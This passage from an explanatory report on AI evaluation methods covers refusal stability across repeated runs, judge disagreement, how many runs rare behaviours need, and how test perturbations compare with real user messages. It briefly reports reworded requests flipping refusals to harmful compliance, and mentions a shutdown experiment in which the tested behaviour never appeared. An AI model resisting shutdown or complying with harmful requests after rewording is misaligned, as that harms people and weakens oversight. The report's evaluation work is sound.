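The last column is higher partly because it covers more runs. Also, many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

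The judge caused some of the changes. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text in all five runs at temperature zero for 154 requests, but the judge gave those responses mixed labels for nine of the requests. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 such requests.

Full compliance was lowest (3.0% of responses) at a temperature of 1.0, even though labels were least stable overall at that setting. Larsen suggests that some of the replies were too incoherent to help anyone.

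The models in this study are small and no longer new. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) includes newer open models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and measures the share of refused prompts that get at least one coherent non-refusal in ten runs. That share also grows with temperature.

Small changes to the request can also affect refusals, but the effect varies by subject, which an overall rate would hide. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the models complied in only 4% to 5% of responses overall. For some kinds of harmful text, more than 20% of refusals flipped to compliance, while requests for working malware never succeeded.

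The definition of failure can also change a comparison between models. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran 90 safety prompts 100 times each at temperature zero. Gemma 3n E4B failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B if only harmful replies counted as failures, 11 times as often if other non-refusals also counted, and 2.5 times as often if gibberish counted too.

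*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judge models and found that their scores agreed closely on unnecessary refusals (correlation 0.99) but much less on harmful compliance (0.36). *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that one rewording of the judge's instructions consistently produced a higher rate of responses judged harmful than two other rewordings with the same meaning. A tester who varies the prompts should therefore keep the judge fixed, then repeat part of the scoring with another judge.

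### How many runs a rare behaviour needs

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request, because the most common label in three runs matched the most common label in all 20 for 95% of requests. Three runs are enough to show what a model usually does, but a safety tester often needs to know whether it ever complies. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, all three runs will be refusals 73% of the time.

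The formula used earlier for an agent's steps, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance of seeing a behaviour at least once in n independent runs. If a behaviour appears in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, in 20 runs and 95% in 300 runs.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Seen in 20 runs | Seen in 300 runs | Seen in 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
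| 1% | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 26% |

By the same formula, a behaviour that never appears in n runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is 14% for 20 runs and 0.3% for the 1,000 runs in the shutdown experiment, where the behaviour never appeared. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 incidents a day.

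Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, found that five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the rate of unsafe responses but missed about half of the prompts that could produce one. They ran 5,694 safety prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554.

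More runs also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, 14% of prompts that always get safe replies will seem to fail at least once in 150 runs. The judge in this study agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, so some of the newly found failures may be false alarms. A person should read the flagged replies when a finding depends on a few rare ones.

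A tester with a budget of 300 runs must also decide how to divide them between different wordings and repeats of each wording. A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs on average may be equally likely under every wording, or one wording in 100 may trigger it every time.

| How the 300 runs are divided | Chance of seeing it if every wording has a 1% rate | Chance of seeing it if one wording in 100 always triggers it |
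|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 300 runs | 95% | 1% |
| 10 wordings, 30 runs each | 95% | 10% |
| 300 wordings, 1 run each | 95% | 95% |

Running many wordings once each is never worse for finding a behaviour than running fewer wordings repeatedly, and can be far better. Repeats are needed afterwards to test whether a wording caused the behaviour or coincided with it. The tester should rerun the wordings that triggered the behaviour, along with a random sample of those that did not, and estimate the rates from the new runs only, so that chance hits in the first runs do not inflate them. This second stage takes many runs. For example, an 80% chance of detecting that a rewording triples a rate from 1% to 3% requires about 770 runs of each version.

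Much rarer behaviour is impractical to test for directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), from researchers at Anthropic, estimates how likely each tested prompt is to produce the behaviour and extrapolates from the prompts most likely to do so. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a staged search. It finds the prompts that produce, for example, the longest tenth of replies, searches near those for prompts that produce still longer ones, and multiplies the shares from each stage. Three stages of one in ten give a probability of one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are strings of tokens generated from another model's vocabulary, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to predict how often real users would see the behaviour.

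## What people really type, and whether the tests resemble it

Researchers chose most of the perturbations described so far because they seemed plausible, without counting how often users or developers produce them. Published chat logs and user studies supply some of those counts.

### What the chat logs contain

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) collected a similar number of conversations from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models.

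| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1.04 million | 1 million |
| Average user message (tokens) | 296 | 70 |
| Standard deviation (tokens) | 1,609 | 143 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Exchanges in English | 53% | 78% |

The standard deviation of message length in WildChat is more than five times the average, so a few very long messages pull the average up and a typical message is much shorter. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,000 English conversations from the two collections, each with at least four user messages on one task. These users wrote an average of 150 words over seven messages, or about 21 words per message.

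Neither the LMSYS conversations nor WildChat is a fair sample of chatbot use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe models rather than use them. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations over six months, and from 32% to 17% of WildChat conversations over a longer period. They conclude that WildChat over-represents expert users. Its later data also contain many messages that reuse one template for tasks such as translation, which looks more like automated use than conversation.

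The collections' basic statistics do not include how often people misspell words or leave out context. A much smaller study does. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WaLLM*, ran a chatbot on WhatsApp and analyzed the messages of its first 96 users:

| Feature of the typed queries | Share |
|---|---|
| Contain a spelling error | 9% |
| Are lists of keywords, not sentences | 11% |
| Need context that the message does not give | 22% |
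| Are not in English | 2% |

About a third of the queries that needed context had nothing relevant earlier in the conversation either. These rates are rough because about six people wrote 80% of the queries. The share of languages other than English is low because the participants recruited were English speakers, and WildChat shows that this share can be quite different elsewhere.

Repeated and rephrased requests are harder to count, and none of these studies gives a rate for ordinary chatbot use. *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2022) studied an older kind of system that suggests products or films. When the system's answers kept failing, persistent users typically rephrased the request, then simplified it, then gave up. A paraphrase test treats each rewording as an independent first attempt, but many real rewordings follow a bad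 answer in the same conversation.

### Paraphrases are more complete than real requests

A good test paraphrase keeps every detail of the original, but people often leave details out of what they type. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators who had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat window conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. In *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (2026), students described programming tasks to a model in ordinary English. Their unsuccessful first prompts left out required inputs, argument names and the type of result the program should return.

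Models that imitate users reproduce how people type poorly. Liu and colleagues told their simulated users that people make typos, are lazy about typing and spread information over several messages. GPT-4o mini still wrote 418 words per conversation, almost three times as many as the real users, with less than a quarter of their error rate. GPT-5.2 roughly matched the error rate but wrote 659 words. Real users' first messages also vary more. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports a score of 94% for them on a measure of distinct word use, compared with 74% for GPT-4o's imitations.

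The difference can affect an agent's measured success rate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

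Participants' mistakes in playing their roles may explain part of that gap. Since τ-bench scores only the final database, an agent can fail because a participant forgot a detail. Participants judged 71% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful. Even so, the τ-bench accuracies in the Princeton study of agents are probably higher than the agents would achieve with real customers.

Testers cannot simply add omissions to their list of perturbations, because leaving out a detail can change the right response. If a customer asks to cancel "my flight" and has two, the agent should ask which one. *AM-Bench* (2026) measured what happens when a request to an agent leaves out or blurs one kind of information:

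- An unclear goal lowered the completion rate by 57.2 points, although some of these "failures" were agents that stopped to ask for information.
- Unclear context made agents use 66,600 more tokens on average, without improving success.
- When the request omitted a constraint, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full request, but every completed run broke the missing constraint.

Unclear goals reduce performance far more than most of the paraphrases in this report do. A test that leaves information out of the prompt needs its own scoring, which gives credit for a sensible question and does not penalize an agent for breaking a rule it was never given.

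### Typos and clutter

The typo experiments described earlier often put errors in 10% of the words of every question. In the WhatsApp study, 9% of messages contained a misspelling. If each message has ten words and each misspelt message has one error, fewer than 1% of all words are wrong. A question with a 10% error rate therefore resembles the occasional message with a typo, and a test set made up entirely of such questions exaggerates the average drop in performance in everyday use. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, whose typo generator follows keyboard layouts, found that a model scored misspelt sentences as less natural as the error rate rose.

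*NoiseQA* (2021) collected real typos by having three people retype questions while seeing the original but not their own typing, so they could not correct their mistakes. These errors occur where a person would make them, unlike misspellings pasted in from a list. They are probably more frequent than in real chats, since chat users can see what they type and phones correct some typos.

People also write differently to machines than to other people. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used a model to score the style of messages sent to Amazon's human agents and to its chatbots. Messages to human agents scored 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness, but no differently for informativeness or clarity. A company that builds its test from old conversations with human staff will therefore use politer messages than its chatbot will receive. Simulated customers are also too polite: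 *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found them always polite and mostly formal, while people were informal about half the time.

Rewriting the messages in a more familiar style lowered the accuracy of Zhang and Yu's model, which identified what customers wanted, by 1.9%. Training on original, terse and formal versions together raised accuracy by 2.9%. But the mixture contained three times as many examples as the original data, so the variety may not account for all of the gain.

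No study cited here measures how often chat users send strings like the 70 random characters that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues added, but such strings are presumably rare. When customers type something like "ORD-58211", it is usually an order number that the model needs. Agents read more clutter, because web pages and database records contain codes, addresses and formatting marks, but no measured rate is available for agents either.

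Long irrelevant text is also unusual in chat. An average WildChat conversation contains about 1,900 tokens, including the replies, and only 3.7% of conversations go beyond ten exchanges. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang use 10,000-token passages, about five times the length of an average conversation. These passages are more like the search results or log files that an agent reads.

### Demonstrations and temperature

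Chat logs reveal little about these two settings, since developers usually control them. *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024) collected 61,448 different prompts from public Python programs. The most common temperature written in the code was 0, followed by 0.7 and 0.5. The 24-configuration grid uses 0.2 and 0.6, which lie within that range, but it omits 0. These programs are from early 2024 or before, and many newer models no longer accept a temperature setting.

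Public code also shows only what a developer chose at one moment. It does not show whether the developer tried other demonstrations or how often a running system replaces them. It also doesn't show how many requests each prompt handles, so a prompt in an abandoned student project counts as much in PromptSet as one that serves a million customers.

### When people use the model themselves

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance changes when members of the public ask the questions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would and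 mostly searched the internet. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they suspected. Each group supplied 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition.

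Incomplete messages explain part of the loss. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only partial information. Users added symptoms later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, about 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the full scenario. Participants' final answers scored at least another 34 points lower. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. Using a model that was perfectly robust to wording would not have prevented this second drop.

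In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a model in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference in wording may explain the different advice, but a single pair cannot establish this, because the same message might also produce different advice if sent twice.

Simulated patients did not reproduce these results. With GPT-4o playing the patient, 60.7% of responses named a relevant condition. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right course of action or all chose a wrong one, so they varied much less than people did. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real participants did.

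Participants were acting out a scenario rather than feeling ill. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and suggest fewer wrong conditions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will carry over to real users.

### Rewording in the style of different groups

An average over users can hide a group for whom the model works badly. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over time, so someone whose way of writing causes errors may keep getting them.

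*Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) tests whether accuracy depends on writing style. The researchers had Llama-2-13B rewrite the situations in 1,954 multiple-choice questions about everyday social life as a person of a given age or gender might. They then tested Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, with no demonstrations and with two.

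| Style | Llama-2, none | Llama-2, two | Mistral, none | Mistral, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9% | 62.4% | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Under 20 | 54.6% | 61.8% | 64.0% | 67.1% |
| 20 to 60 | 57.7% | 64.7% | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| Over 60 | 56.8% | 63.1% | 65.5% | 68.2% |
| Female | 56.8% | 63.7% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Male | 57.6% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 67.5% |

The young style lowered accuracy in all four columns. Each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the smaller differences between styles may be due to chance. Adding two demonstrations raised accuracy, as Arora and colleagues stress, but for Mistral it also widened the gap between the original and young styles from 2.4 points to more than 4.

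No young people wrote the text, so the results don't show that these models understand young people less well. Llama-2 generated each style from only the name of the group. The young versions use "totally" 753 times, and in one of them a character heads to Mexico for "serious chillaxation". Some rewrites also changed the meaning. Among the questions a model got wrong only in the female style, the researchers judged 36% of the paraphrases invalid, often because Llama-2 had added politeness or kindness to the story. For the male style, the figure was 13%. Testing how well a model serves different groups requires messages written by members of those groups.

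### Weighting the perturbations

A robustness score is an average over the configurations that the tester chose. To predict accuracy in use, each configuration needs a weight equal to its share of real requests:

```
expected accuracy = w_1*A_1 + w_2*A_2 + ... + w_K*A_K
```

A_v is again the accuracy under configuration v, and the weights w_v add up to 1. Most studies give every configuration the same weight, which assumes that users send random strings as often as ordinary rewordings.

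The invented example below compares two models under four perturbations:

| Perturbation | Model A | Model B | Equal weights | Weights for a chat service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 90% | 84% | 25% | 80% |
| Typos | 88% | 82% | 25% | 15% |
| Random strings | 70% | 84% | 25% | 1% |
| Long irrelevant text | 72% | 82% | 25% | 4% |

With equal weights, model B scores 83% and model A scores 80%. With the weights for a chat service, the same test results put model A ahead, 88.8% to 83.6%.

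The weights don't need to be exact. If random strings and long text are equally common, model A is the better choice as long as the two together make up less than a third of requests. A company may not know whether the true share is 3% or 8%, but model A is better in either case. For an agent that spends most of its time reading documents, model A could easily be the worse choice.

Weighting matters even more for strict agreement, which counts a changed answer in full no matter how rare the cause. If random strings appear in 1% of requests but change the correctness of 20% of a model's otherwise stable answers, including them in the test can lower strict agreement by 20 points. Yet when two users ask the same question, the strings add only about 0.4 points to the chance that one gets a right answer and the other a wrong one.

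Public logs are a poor source of weights for a particular product, as the differences between WildChat and Copilot show. A developer with a running service can count typos, languages and long inputs in a sample of its own traffic. The developer should also count combinations, because hurried users may misspell words and leave out details in the same message, and separate rates would not show how often that happens.

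### Why artificial tests remain useful

Logs make it hard to isolate the effect of how a message is written. Two users who write differently usually also want different things, and the log does not show how the model would have answered a cleaner version of either message. If misspelt requests get worse answers, the cause could be the spelling, missing details or the difficulty of the questions. In an artificial test, a tester can isolate the effect of a typo by adding it to a fixed question and running both versions repeatedly.

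Artificial tests can also reveal failures that a sample of logs would miss, since a modest sample may not include a rare kind of input. Such an input still matters if it makes an agent delete the wrong file, even though it has little effect on an average score. A new product has no logs, so its developers have to start with invented inputs.

Zhou and colleagues make a similar case for simulated users, which are fast and repeatable enough to compare many agents. They recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order. Giving the simulator better instructions may not replace that check. When they rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a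 100-point scale.

Testers can also combine the two approaches by starting from real messages. For each message in a sample, a person who knows what the user wanted writes a clean, complete version, and the tester runs the model several times on both versions. The difference in accuracy measures the effect of users' real errors and omissions, in their natural proportions.
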